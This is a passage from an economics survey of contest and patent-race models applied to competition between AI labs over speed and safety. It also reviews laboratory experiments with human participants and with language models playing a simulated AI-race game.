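- Lab 2 makes no effort with probability 2/3. Otherwise it also picks an effort between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
- Lab 3 stays out.

To check this, suppose lab 1 puts in effort x. It beats lab 2 with probability (2 + x)/3, so its expected profit is 3 × (2 + x)/3 − x = 2, whatever x is. If lab 2 puts in x, it wins with probability x, so its expected profit is x − x = 0. Neither lab can gain by changing its effort. Lab 3 would have to beat both of them for a prize worth only 0.9 to it, so it would lose money at any positive effort.

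Lab 1's effort averages 0.5 and lab 2's averages one third of 0.5, so expected total effort is 0.667. In general, if the two highest values are v₁ and v₂ and the third is lower than both, the expected total is

(v₂/2) × (1 + v₂/v₁).

Since v₁ appears only in the denominator, expected total effort falls when the strongest lab values the prize more. If lab 1 valued the prize at just over 1 instead of 3, the total would be close to 1. Lab 1 would choose its effort in the same way in both cases, because it never needs to put in more than lab 2 would be willing to match. The total differs only because lab 2 stays out more often when it faces a stronger rival.

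If two or more labs in the auction share the highest value, expected total effort equals that value, so a third or fourth identical lab adds nothing. In the simple Tullock contest, each additional identical lab raises the total. If the leader values the prize at 2 and its only rival values it at 1, the expected total in the auction is 0.75. If a third lab that also values the prize at 1 enters, there are infinitely many equilibria, with expected totals from about 0.724 to 0.75, so its entry can lower the total slightly but cannot raise it.

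### The exclusion principle

Removing the strongest contestant can make the others compete harder. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) studied this in *Rigging the lobbying process*, where lobbyists pay a politician in the hope of winning a political favour. They found that a politician who wants the largest payments may do best to exclude some lobbyists, particularly those who value the favour most. Economists call this the *exclusion principle*.

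In the example with values of 3, 1 and 0.9, removing lab 1 leaves two labs with almost equal values. Lab 2 now picks an effort between 0 and 0.9, and lab 3 does the same but stays out one time in ten. Expected total effort rises from 0.667 to 0.855. The table compares this with a simple Tullock contest among the same labs.

| Values of the labs in the race | All-pay auction: expected total | Tullock contest: total |
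|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 and 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.818 |
| 1 and 0.9 (strongest removed) | 0.855 | 0.474 |
| 3 and 0.9 (second removed) | 0.585 | 0.692 |
| 3 and 1 (third removed) | 0.667 | 0.750 |

In the Tullock contest, lab 1's effort is originally 0.595 and the other two labs' combined effort is 0.223. When lab 1 leaves, the other two more than double their combined effort to 0.474, but total effort still falls. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that the exclusion principle never applies to this contest, which Fang calls a lottery. Each unit of effort in a lottery adds to a weak lab's chance of winning, while in an auction the lab wins only if no rival exerts more effort. A strong rival therefore discourages a weak lab less in a lottery. For these three labs, the effect of removing the strongest on total effort must therefore change sign at some value of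 r between 1 and infinity.

Even in the auction, removing the strongest lab raises the expected total only if the remaining labs value the prize similarly enough. In this example, lab 3 must value the prize at more than about 0.76. If it valued the prize at 0.5, the expected total would fall from 0.667 to 0.375. Removing lab 1 also raises the expected highest effort much less than the expected total, from 0.556 to only 0.585. If danger depends mainly on the leading lab, the change in total effort therefore overstates the increase in danger.

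Fang also compares the two contests under a cap on effort. Che and Gale had found that a cap can raise total spending in a two-player auction, and Fang shows that this cannot happen in the lottery. Suppose only labs 1 and 2 are racing in the auction, with values of 3 and 1, and a regulator caps effort at 0.49. Both labs then go to the cap, and each wins half the time. Total effort rises from an expected 0.667 to 0.98 because the stronger lab can no longer outbid the weaker one. A strict enough cap would still lower the total. A cap of 0.3, for example, would reduce it to 0.6.

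An organiser who wants more effort can do better by handicapping the leader than by excluding it. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* finds that the exclusion principle no longer applies if the organiser can favour particular contestants through the rules. If each unit of lab 1's effort counted as a third of a unit, labs 1 and 2 would compete as equals and the expected total would rise to 2. A regulator who wants a slower race should therefore be wary of measures that handicap the leader just enough to give its rivals a chance.

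### An early model of the race for general AI

Naudé and Dimitri apply an "all-pay contest" to the race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle any problem a human can. Every team in their model pays for its investment whether it wins or not, but the team that invests most does not win for certain. If team i invests xᵢ and its rival invests xⱼ, team i wins with probability

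aᵢxᵢ/(bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ).

Here aᵢ is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and bᵢ reflects how difficult the research is for the team. With bᵢ = 0.2, a team that has no rivals and invests 0.2 has half its highest possible chance of success.

The model also differs from the auction in what the teams want. They maximise their chance of winning, subject only to not expecting a loss. If a unit of investment costs the team cᵢ and the prize is worth 1, the team breaks even when total investment equals

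ρᵢ = aᵢ/cᵢ − bᵢ.

Each team therefore invests just enough to bring total effort up to its own ρ, and nothing if its rivals have already reached that level. An active team cuts one unit of effort for each unit its rivals add, which is exactly the borderline case where total effort stops responding to a rival's increase.

Only the team with the highest ρ invests in equilibrium, and total investment equals that ρ. For example, suppose three teams each have a = 1 and b = 0.2, with unit costs of 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Their values of ρ are 1.8, 1.05 and 0.8. Team 1 invests 1.8 and wins with probability 0.9, and the other two invest nothing. If several teams tie for the highest ρ, any division of the total among them is an equilibrium.

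The model therefore predicts a single competitor unless there is an exact tie. Naudé and Dimitri's estimate of about half a dozen serious contenders comes from the state of the field in 2018, not from the equations. At that time, three firms dominated US patent applications in areas such as machine learning.

The result also depends on the leading team's aim. If team 1 maximised profit instead, it would invest only 0.47. Team 2 would join and invest 0.58, but total investment would still fall from 1.8 to 1.05.

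The exclusion principle does not hold in this model, even though the model's name suggests an all-pay auction. Total investment always equals the highest ρ, so removing the strongest team cannot raise it. In the example, total investment falls from 1.8 to 1.05. A newcomer raises the total only if its ρ is higher than everyone else's, and it then drives all the others out.

The difference matters for Naudé and Dimitri's proposal to tax the winner more heavily the more unfriendly its AI is to human interests. Suppose team 1's design would be taxed at 50 percent and team 2's would not be taxed. Team 1's ρ then falls from 1.8 to 0.8, team 2 takes over the race, and total investment falls to 1.05. In the all-pay auction with values of 3, 1 and 0.9, the same tax would halve the leader's value to 1.5. The leader would stay in the race, but lab 2 would compete more often, and expected total effort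 would rise from 0.667 to 0.833.

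## What makes AI developers' efforts substitutes or complements

The contest models so far differ on how a lab responds when its rivals increase their effort. In the simple Tullock contest, the lab increases its own effort if it has a better than even chance of winning and reduces it otherwise. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, an active team always cuts its effort by exactly as much as its rivals add. Economists found a similar difference between models of patent races around 1980, which came from a single assumption about when firms pay for their research.

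### When labs pay for their research

In a patent race, several firms (here called labs) try to make the same discovery, and the first to succeed gets the prize. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, assumed that each lab pays for all its research at the start. An effort of s buys a discovery rate h(s), the chance of success per unit of time for a lab that has not succeeded yet. Let Q be the sum of all labs' discovery rates. Lab i then comes first with probability h(sᵢ)/Q. Waiting for the prize reduces its value by a factor Q/(r + Q), where r is the interest rate, so the lab's payoff is

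V × h(sᵢ)/(r + Q) − sᵢ.

This is the general contest that Acemoglu and Jensen study, with the interest rate in place of R.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed the timing of the costs. Each lab pays a fixed cost F at the start, and then pays s per unit of time until somebody wins. A faster race means fewer payments, so the payoff becomes

(V × h(sᵢ) − sᵢ)/(r + Q) − F.

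Both are aggregative games with the same aggregate. Apart from the fixed cost, they differ only in whether the lab's spending is divided by r + Q.

To see how this affects the replies, let W be the value of a lab's place in the race, leaving out whatever it has already paid. W is Vh/(r + Q) in Loury's model and (Vh − s)/(r + Q) in Lee and Wilde's. A lab that wins gains V but gives up its place in the race, so a win is worth V − W to it. Differentiating each payoff with respect to the lab's own effort and setting the result to zero gives

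Loury: h′(sᵢ) × (V − W) = r + Q,

Lee and Wilde: h′(sᵢ) × (V − W) = 1.

When rivals increase their effort, the lab's place in the race loses value, so V − W rises in both models. In Lee and Wilde's model, nothing else in the condition changes, so the lab raises its effort until diminishing returns have lowered h′ enough to restore the equality. Efforts are therefore complements in this model.

In Loury's model, the right-hand side rises too. The race will probably end sooner, so an extra unit of effort has less time to succeed but costs as much as before. Either effect can be larger. A lab's best reply rises with its rivals' effort if its own discovery rate exceeds r plus its rivals' combined rate, and falls if it is lower. This is the same one-half threshold as in the Tullock contest. If two or more labs make equal efforts, each is below the threshold, so efforts are substitutes near a symmetric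 equilibrium.

The table gives a lab's best reply in each model when the discovery rate is the square root of effort and the prize is worth 8.

| Rivals' combined discovery rate plus r | Best reply, paid at the start | Best reply, paid per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 7.5 |

One column gives a single payment and the other a rate of spending, so only the direction of change within each column is meaningful.

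With diminishing returns, both models satisfy uniform local solvability, so a positive shock to one lab raises total effort Q or leaves it unchanged, whether its rivals respond by speeding up or slowing down.

### What the loser gets

In both patent races, the losers get nothing. In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008), the loser can earn something by imitating the winner. The race has two identical firms with running costs, as in Lee and Wilde's model, so each firm again puts in more effort when V − W is larger.

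Suppose a firm receives a payoff of L if it loses the race, and its place in the race is worth W. When a rival succeeds, the firm loses W and receives L. If L is less than W, a faster rival lowers W. This makes winning more valuable relative to staying in the race, so the firm speeds up. If L is more than W, the firm would rather see its rival succeed than keep racing. A faster rival then raises W, so the firm slows down. Efforts are complements in the first case and substitutes in the second, although the cost structure is the same.

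In Doraszelski's numerical example, the prize is worth 0.23. If the loser gets nothing, each firm's effort is about 0.17, roughly twice the 0.085 that would be best for the two firms jointly. If the loser can copy the discovery immediately and for free, each firm's effort falls to 0.073, below the joint optimum of 0.129. Under the same equations, efforts switch from complements to substitutes when the loser's payoff rises above about 0.12, a little over half of the prize. This threshold equals the value of the race to a firm with no rival.

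How easily a lab can catch up matters as much as when it pays its costs. If a lab that comes second can soon sell a similar system, it may prefer to let a rival pay to get there first. If the winner can lock in its customers, or use its system to pull further ahead, the loser earns little and the race looks more like Lee and Wilde's model.

### Which of these costs AI labs pay

AI labs pay both up-front and running costs. A data centre is mostly an up-front cost, because the lab commits the money before anyone knows who will win and gets no refund if a rival succeeds early. But only the part the lab could not recover counts, so a lab that could rent out its chips after losing, or use them to serve customers, has risked much less than the construction bill. Salaries and electricity are running costs, because the lab can stop paying them when the race is over.

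Spending on training runs can be a running cost or an upfront cost. It is a running cost if the race lasts years, each run takes months, and the lab pays for one run after another. It is an upfront cost if a single run decides the race, because the lab then commits most of its spending before it learns the result.

Moving existing compute into research is also closer to a running cost. In Gan's model, a lab uses the same chips to serve customers and do research, so moving chips into capability research reduces its revenue from customers, but only until it moves them back. A lab's two main decisions could therefore move in opposite directions. If it expects its rivals to do more, it might build fewer data centres but give more of its existing compute to research.

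When each unit of effort involves both kinds of cost, a fairly small up-front part can be enough to make efforts substitutes. Suppose that N identical labs compete, the discovery rate is the square root of effort, the loser gets nothing and there is no discounting. Near the symmetric equilibrium, efforts are substitutes if the labs pay more than

1/(2N − 3)

of their expected costs up front. That is a third with three labs, a fifth with four and a seventh with five. With two labs, efforts are complements for any mixture of the two costs.

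Different returns to effort would give different thresholds, but the reason the thresholds fall with N is general. A lab with many rivals has only a small chance of winning, so its place in the race is worth little to begin with. Extra rival effort therefore cannot lower W by much, and it mainly shortens the time in which the up-front spending can pay off.

### When danger is the cost of speed

In Gan's model, labs hold back only because faster research adds danger. Their payoffs include neither spending nor revenue from customers. Effort s is again the share of compute that each of N labs gives to capability research. A higher share brings forward T(s), the date when the lab reaches the end of the period the model covers. It also changes H(s), the cumulative hazard over that period.

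A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have. If there is none, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π. Lab i's payoff is

Uᵢ = e^(−ΣH(sⱼ)/N) × e^(−rT(sᵢ)) × (B + Πpᵢ).

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe occurs at any lab. The second reflects the cost of waiting, and pᵢ is the lab's chance of winning the prize:

pᵢ = hᵢ/Q, where hᵢ = e^(−κT(sᵢ)) and Q = h₁ + … + hₙ.

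Economists call this a *logit contest*. As in Jensen's exponential example, only differences matter, and here they are differences between arrival dates. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. Gan sets it to 0.075 per month, so a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by about 2.5. A lab with a one-year lead over two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

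Labs in this model affect one another through the prize and through the danger, which seems to require two aggregates. Taking logarithms shows that one is enough to find the best replies:

ln Uᵢ = −ΣH(sⱼ)/N − rT(sᵢ) + ln(B + Πpᵢ).

The rivals' hazards are now separate terms that lab i cannot influence, so they don't change which effort is best. If the rivals' research has a 20 percent chance of destroying everything, every option open to lab i is worth 20 percent less, but the options keep the same order. Rivals' choices affect lab i's decision only through pᵢ, and therefore only through Q. The labs care about more than one aggregate, but they respond as players in an aggregative game would.

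This simplification depends on a catastrophe destroying everything at stake in the lab's decision. If the lab also had to pay for its research whether or not a catastrophe occurred, the risk of rivals causing one would lower the expected return to research but not its cost. A higher risk from rivals would then be a reason for the lab to do less research, which pushes towards efforts being substitutes.

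What remains is to see how the lab's reply depends on its chance of winning. Arriving a month earlier raises pᵢ by about κpᵢ(1 − pᵢ). As a proportion of the lab's payoff, the gain from the prize is therefore

κ × Πp(1 − p)/(B + Πp).

When rivals speed up, p falls, which changes both the numerator and the denominator of this gain. The numerator term p(1 − p) shrinks if p is below one half, so an extra month of speed wins less of the prize. The denominator shrinks because the lab has less to lose in a catastrophe, which makes it more willing to take risks. The lab slows down if most of its wealth is in B, because its stake then hardly changes, and speeds up if most of it is in the hoped-for prize, because its stake then shrinks with its chances of winning.

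Differentiating with respect to p gives an expression with the same sign as

B(1 − 2p) − Πp².

Efforts are substitutes for the lab when this is positive. If N labs are equal, p is 1/N, and the condition becomes

Π/B < N(N − 2).

The table gives this threshold for different numbers of labs. The last column expresses the threshold as the prize's share of everything the industry could own, Π/(Π + NB).

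| Equal labs | Efforts are substitutes if Π/B is below | Prize as a share of industry value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, so never | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 15 | 3/4 |

Gan assumes three labs and a prize that makes up half of the industry's value, which puts the model exactly on the boundary between substitutes and complements. If all three labs are equal and one slightly changes its research share, the others do not respond.

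We cannot tell from the labs' behaviour whether the true prize is above or below the boundary. Gan chooses κ so that labs in the model put half of their compute into research, but that target fixes only the product of κ and the prize's share. A small prize that depends heavily on speed would produce the same race as a large prize that depends on it less. If one lab held back, its rivals would speed up if the prize were small and slow down if it were large.

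The condition also has a version for unequal labs. A lab does more when its rivals do more if its chance of winning is above

1/(1 + √(1 + Π/B)),

and less if its chance is below this. If the prize is tiny compared with B, the threshold is one half, as in the Tullock contest. It falls to a third when Π/B is 3, and towards zero as the prize comes to dominate. The leader is therefore the lab most likely to match a rival's acceleration, and a lab far behind is the most likely to ease off.

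This explains why large and small changes have different effects in Gan's calibration. When one of three equal labs slows down sharply, the other two each have a better than one-third chance of winning, which puts them above the threshold, so they slow down too. But labs respond only weakly when their chances are close to the threshold. With Gan's numbers, the prize makes arriving a month earlier worth 2.5 percent of the payoff for a lab with a one-third chance of winning, and still 2.25 percent for a lab with a 20 or 50 percent chance.

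A lab's concern for the rest of the world affects how it responds to rivals. Suppose a lab counts a catastrophe as a loss of D on top of the loss of its own business. Leaving discounting aside, its payoff is the survival probability times (B + D + Πp), minus D, so the extra loss works like a larger B. It makes the lab slower overall, but it also lowers the ratio that determines its response to rivals. With three equal labs and Gan's other numbers, any positive D makes efforts substitutes. A lab that cared about the harm to others would then speed up slightly when a rival slowed down, because its better chance of winning would make speed more rewarding, while its stake in avoiding catastrophe would grow by proportionally less.

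### A budget split between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety work lowers the risk of what they call doom but delays AGI's arrival.

Companies' efforts on speed behave like complements in this model. If one company convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work. This makes the race safer and can leave every company better off.

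An invented example with the same trade-off shows one assumption that can produce this response. Each lab spends a share s of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. It comes first with probability sᵢ/Q, where Q is the sum of the shares, and if it does, its system is safe with probability 1 − sᵢ. A safe win is worth V and every other outcome is worth nothing, so the payoff is

V × (sᵢ/Q) × (1 − sᵢ).

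The logarithm of this payoff rises with the lab's own share at the rate

1/sᵢ − 1/(1 − sᵢ) − 1/Q.

When rivals do more, Q rises and the last term shrinks, so the lab has more reason to speed up. Efforts are therefore complements however many labs there are, even for labs with very little chance of winning.

The important assumption is that a lab suffers from its own neglect of safety only if it wins. When rivals put in more effort, the lab's chance of winning and its expected harm from neglecting safety fall in the same proportion. In the simple Tullock contest, a lab bears the burden of its effort even if it loses, so a lab with poor chances gives up.

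In an example with two labs, each spends a third of its budget on speed in equilibrium. If one lab commits to 30 percent, the other's best reply falls to about 32 percent, and both get higher payoffs than in equilibrium. If it commits to 10 percent, the other's best reply falls to 23 percent, but the lab that committed gets a lower payoff than in equilibrium.

A catastrophe would also harm the labs that did not cause it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can keep labs racing even when the expected value of achieving artificial general intelligence is negative. Dziuda explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's account that a lab that stays out is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes, so it may as well try to win. If every lab in the invented example also suffers a fixed loss whenever the winner's system is unsafe, equal labs race more slowly, but their efforts are still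 complements near the equilibrium.

The results could change if firms could use their resources for something other than speed or safety. In the invented example, money not spent on speed can only go to safety. If a lab could return that money to shareholders instead, speed would cost the lab money whether it won or lost, which would push efforts back towards being substitutes.

### Contests in which efforts are always substitutes

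In some contests, whether efforts are substitutes or complements doesn't depend on a competitor's chances of winning. A Tullock contest with a large enough chance that nobody wins is one example. *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2023) presents another, in which effort works by improving the odds of a good result.

In some contests, each competitor draws its performance from either a good or a bad probability distribution, and the best performance wins. Effort raises the chance of drawing from the good one. An AI lab would be in this position if it spent money looking for a promising research direction and its results then depended partly on luck. When all competitors draw from the same two distributions, more effort by one never gives another a reason to increase its own.

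A simplified version shows why. Suppose there are three labs, a good draw always beats a bad one, and chance decides ties. If neither rival ever gets a good draw, lab 1 wins for certain with a good draw and a third of the time with a bad one, so a good draw is worth two thirds of the prize. If both rivals always get good draws, lab 1 wins a third of the time with a good draw and never with a bad one, so a good draw is worth only one third. As the rivals become more likely to get good draws, the value of a good draw to lab 1 falls steadily from two thirds to one third, and lab 1's effort falls with it.

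With only two labs, a good draw adds exactly one half to the chance of winning, whatever the rival does, so neither lab responds to the other. This can reverse the exclusion principle. In a three-player contest of the kind Kirkegaard studies, if excluding a player raises total effort, that player is the weakest rather than the strongest, because the two strongest players then no longer discourage each other.

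Kirkegaard's model also makes it easier to study competitors that do not know each other's budgets. A lab only needs to know the average probability that a rival will get a good draw. In a Tullock contest with the same uncertainty, the same news may lead some labs to speed up and others to slow down, depending on their budgets or prize values.

### When each firm can watch the other

In every model so far, each lab chooses a constant level of effort. The economist Jennifer Reinganum objected in 1982 that this makes Loury's and Lee and Wilde's models static, and argued that firms must be able to adjust their spending as they learn more. The objection matters little for a simple patent race. Doraszelski shows that firms free to vary their effort still keep it constant if they discount both costs and benefits and the race has no fixed end date. The chance of a discovery depends only on current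 effort, so the firms face the same situation every day until one of them succeeds.

AI labs accumulate capability, so their situation changes over time. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each choose any development speed from zero to one at every moment. Development costs nothing at any speed. A safety threshold advances at a constant rate between those limits. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise more with its own capability than they fall with its rival's, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

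The paper compares a racing plan, in which a firm goes at full speed whatever happens, with a pacing plan. Under the pacing plan, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A firm that is ahead may go some distance above the safety threshold, but then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. Firms that are level and slightly above the threshold pause, then advance at the same rate as the threshold. If they are too far above it for waiting to be worthwhile, they race.

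The same increase in a rival's effort can have different effects depending on who is ahead and how far both firms are from safety, so no single reply curve describes these plans. A follower races whether or not the leader is moving. A leader that has paused may start again because its rival has caught up. If two firms are advancing together and one breaks away, the other speeds up.

Only racing can be an equilibrium when the hazard is low, and only pacing can be one when it is high. At intermediate levels either is possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A higher hazard, faster progress in safety and more patient firms all favour pacing.

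For example, suppose the two firms start together at the safety threshold, racing together makes their profits grow by 10 percent a year, and the threshold advances at half the firms' full speed. If they keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow by 5 percent a year, but they face no risk. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, both firms do better by keeping pace whenever that hazard is more than 5 percent a year.

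Firms may race despite the danger. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by stopping, because the rival will keep advancing the frontier. A leader can, at least until its rival catches up. If the hazard is high enough, the leader will stop, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

Pacing also depends on how quickly a firm notices that its rival has broken away. Fudenberg and Koh examine a case in which new capabilities stay hidden inside a firm for a fixed time and bring neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys them. The longer this lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain pacing.

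## What experiments and research-spending data show about rivals' responses

The models' predictions about how rivals respond differ because their assumptions about costs, prizes and danger differ. Evidence of how people and firms behave can help test these models. In the simple Tullock contest, adding an equal contestant should raise total effort but reduce each existing contestant's effort. Economists have tested both predictions by paying people to compete for small prizes.

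### Contests with more players

In *An Experimental Analysis of Rent Seeking under Varying Competitive Conditions*, Anderson and Stafford (2003) ran one-off contests in which each participant's chance of winning equalled their share of total spending. Participants stated what they would spend in several settings. In the settings where everyone's costs were equal, groups had two, three, four, five or ten members. Thirty-one people competed for one prize and 47 for a prize twice as large.

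In *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014) had 156 participants play ten rounds, which let them learn from experience. Each participant always played in a group of the same size (two, four or nine), but with different people from round to round. In each round, everyone received 1,200 tokens and could spend any part of them on a chance of winning 1,000 more.

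The table gives total spending as a multiple of the prize. The figures for Anderson and Stafford's experiment use percentages from the review of earlier studies in *Endogenous entry in contests* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2010).

| Players | Theory | Anderson and Stafford, smaller prize | Anderson and Stafford, larger prize | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
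| 3 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 1.32 | – |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.80 | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.85 | 2.42 | – |
| 9 | 0.89 | – | – | 2.93 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.65 | 2.22 | – |

Total spending rises with the number of players, as theory predicts, except for a small fall between five and ten players in Anderson and Stafford's experiment. But it soon exceeds the value of the prize, which cannot happen in equilibrium.

The experiments give less support to the prediction that each contestant spends less in larger groups. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the average participant spent 331 tokens in groups of two, 300 in groups of four and 326 in groups of nine, while theory predicts 250, 188 and 99. The differences between the observed averages are small enough to be due to chance. In Anderson and Stafford's contests for the smaller prize, individual spending was 48 percent of the prize in pairs, 57 percent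 in groups of five and 26 percent in groups of ten.

So the total rose for a different reason than in the theory's equilibrium, where existing contestants cut back, but by less than the newcomer adds. The participants in the 2014 experiment barely cut back, so their total grew almost in proportion to their number. It more than quadrupled as the number of players rose from two to nine, whereas the theory predicts a rise of 78 percent.

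Neither experiment shows how people react when a newcomer joins a contest. Lim and colleagues compared groups of different sizes, each made up of different people, and Anderson and Stafford's participants answered for each setting without seeing anyone join.

### Why people overspend

Lim and colleagues calculated a participant's best reply, the spending that would have earned the most given what the others actually spent. It fell from about 211 tokens with one rival to 121 with three and zero with eight, but participants did not follow it. When they changed their spending between rounds, they moved towards the best reply 65 percent of the time in pairs, 58 percent in groups of four and 49 percent, no better than chance, in groups of nine.

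Whether the laboratory results predict the direction of change elsewhere depends on why people overspend. They may do so partly because they enjoy winning, but this cannot be the whole explanation. To account for the spending, the enjoyment would have to be worth about a third of the prize in pairs and 2.3 times the prize in groups of nine. If enjoyment were the only reason, it would add to the value of the prize, so the theory would still hold with a larger prize and total effort would still rise with entry.

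Contestants may also care about earning more than their rivals. Morgan and colleagues show that if contestants maximise the difference between their own earnings and their rivals' average, total spending equals the prize however many contestants there are. The totals in the table don't fit this explanation either, since they start below the prize and end far above it.

Lim and colleagues favour error as the explanation. In their model, people choose an amount more often the higher its expected earnings, but they do not always choose the best one. Somebody who chose at random would spend half of the 1,200 tokens on average, whatever the number of rivals. Participants' spending falls between this and the equilibrium. The fitted model predicts average spending of 345, 307 and 321 tokens for the three group sizes, close to what participants spent. The close fit depends partly on assuming that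 people choose less precisely in larger groups, so it is weaker evidence than if one level of precision explained all three.

Error would also explain why some contestants spend too little. Two of the studies that Morgan and colleagues review gave participants in groups of four much less money than the prize was worth. Participants in these studies spent between 68 and 71 percent of the equilibrium amount, while random choice would have produced 74 percent. Morgan and colleagues warn that the studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that people's budgets affect how much they spend. If the same is true of AI labs, a lab that has just raised a large sum might speed up even if neither the prize nor its rivals have changed.

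Firms can hire specialists to avoid such errors, and those that keep losing money may leave. Morgan and colleagues tested the effect of leaving by letting people choose between a contest and a safe payment in each of 50 rounds. When the prize was large, spending came close to the equilibrium level as people gained experience. But too few people entered, and those who did earned about 10 percent more than those who stayed out. When the prize was small, entry and spending fell over time but stayed too high, and entrants earned about 5 percent less than those who stayed out. A larger prize attracted more contestants and more spending, as theory predicts for a shock that favours everyone.

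According to Sheremeta (2013), people overspend in all-pay auctions too, but average effort in rank-order tournaments is close to what theory predicts. In these tournaments the best performance wins, and performance usually depends on both effort and luck. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*, by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2015), covers both formats as well as Tullock contests.

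List, van Soest and colleagues, in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, show in theory that adding contestants to a tournament makes each one try harder if very good luck is common, and less hard if it is rare. An AI lab hoping for a rare breakthrough and one making steady improvements might therefore respond to a new competitor in opposite ways.

*Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* finds that seeing rivals' choices lowers spending when one winner takes the whole prize, but raises it when contestants share the prize in proportion to their spending. The two contests have the same equilibrium for people who care only about average earnings. Publishing each lab's research compute could thus reduce spending in a race for a single breakthrough but increase it in a competition for market share.

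### Two people in an AI race

Contest experiments seldom include danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play as companies in a two-company race. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did.

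The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end received 100 units, and tied players shared them. But a winning or tied player, unlike a losing one, might suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

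After the first round, the 338 participants in the analysis chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had planned to compare the two higher levels and found no difference between them. They added the lowest level later. Participants' willingness to accept risk in a separate gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

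Further analysis suggested that participants responded to their rivals. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, depending on the regression. In another regression, which allowed for some pairs being more inclined to Unsafe play throughout, the ratio was only about 1.3 and not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these figures do not isolate cause and effect, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

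The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often, but this result is statistically significant in only one of the two main regressions. After a round in which only the participant chose Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead chose Unsafe more often. In a simpler regression that does not separate these cases, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

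The payoffs also give players a reason to match each other. The table shows a player's expected earnings if each player had to choose one action for the whole race.

| Maximum risk | Rival always Safe: play Safe | Rival always Safe: play Unsafe | Rival always Unsafe: play Safe | Rival always Unsafe: play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
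| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At the two higher risk levels, each player does better by matching the rival's choice, so speed is a strategic complement in this restricted game. As in the earlier example of a budget split between speed and safety, this is because neglecting safety harms a player only if that player wins. A Safe player loses the race to a faster rival, and so gains nothing by avoiding a setback. The experiment can show whether people respond to such incentives, but not whether AI labs face them.

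The experiment also cannot show how a lab would adjust a research budget, because choosing Unsafe combines more speed, more danger and a higher immediate payment, and participants could not spend slightly more or drop out. In the full game, even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, which makes the race more like an all-pay auction than a Tullock contest. At the two higher risk levels, a player whose rival always chooses Safe therefore does best to choose Unsafe just once.

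### Language models in larger races

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and extended it to more than two companies. In each round, the companies divide a fixed benefit in proportion to their speeds, and each Safe company loses 1. A company's payoff for the round therefore depends only on its own speed and the total speed, as in an aggregative game. The final prize does not fit this form, since it depends on which company is furthest ahead.

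Two small OpenAI models each played against copies of themselves in groups of three, four and five. They played 180 races, ten for each combination of model, group size and risk level. The table gives the percentage of choices that were Unsafe.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 26.8 | 87.0 |
| 5 | 21.9 | 84.0 |

For both models, the rate rises when a fourth company is added and falls when a fifth is added. Pham and colleagues do not attribute this to competition alone, because a larger group also changes the payoffs and lengthens the prompt. The change in payoffs is arguably part of entry, since a newcomer reduces everyone's share, but the longer prompt has no counterpart in the theory.

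The game also makes it hard for total speed to fall when a company joins. Every company moves at least one step per round, so four companies move at least 4 steps in total, while three can move at most 4.5. GPT-5-nano's results imply that total speed rose from about 3.2 steps per round with three companies to 4.5 with four and 5.5 with five. Most of that increase comes from the one step per round that each added company must take. The theorems, by contrast, allow labs to cut back to almost nothing or leave.

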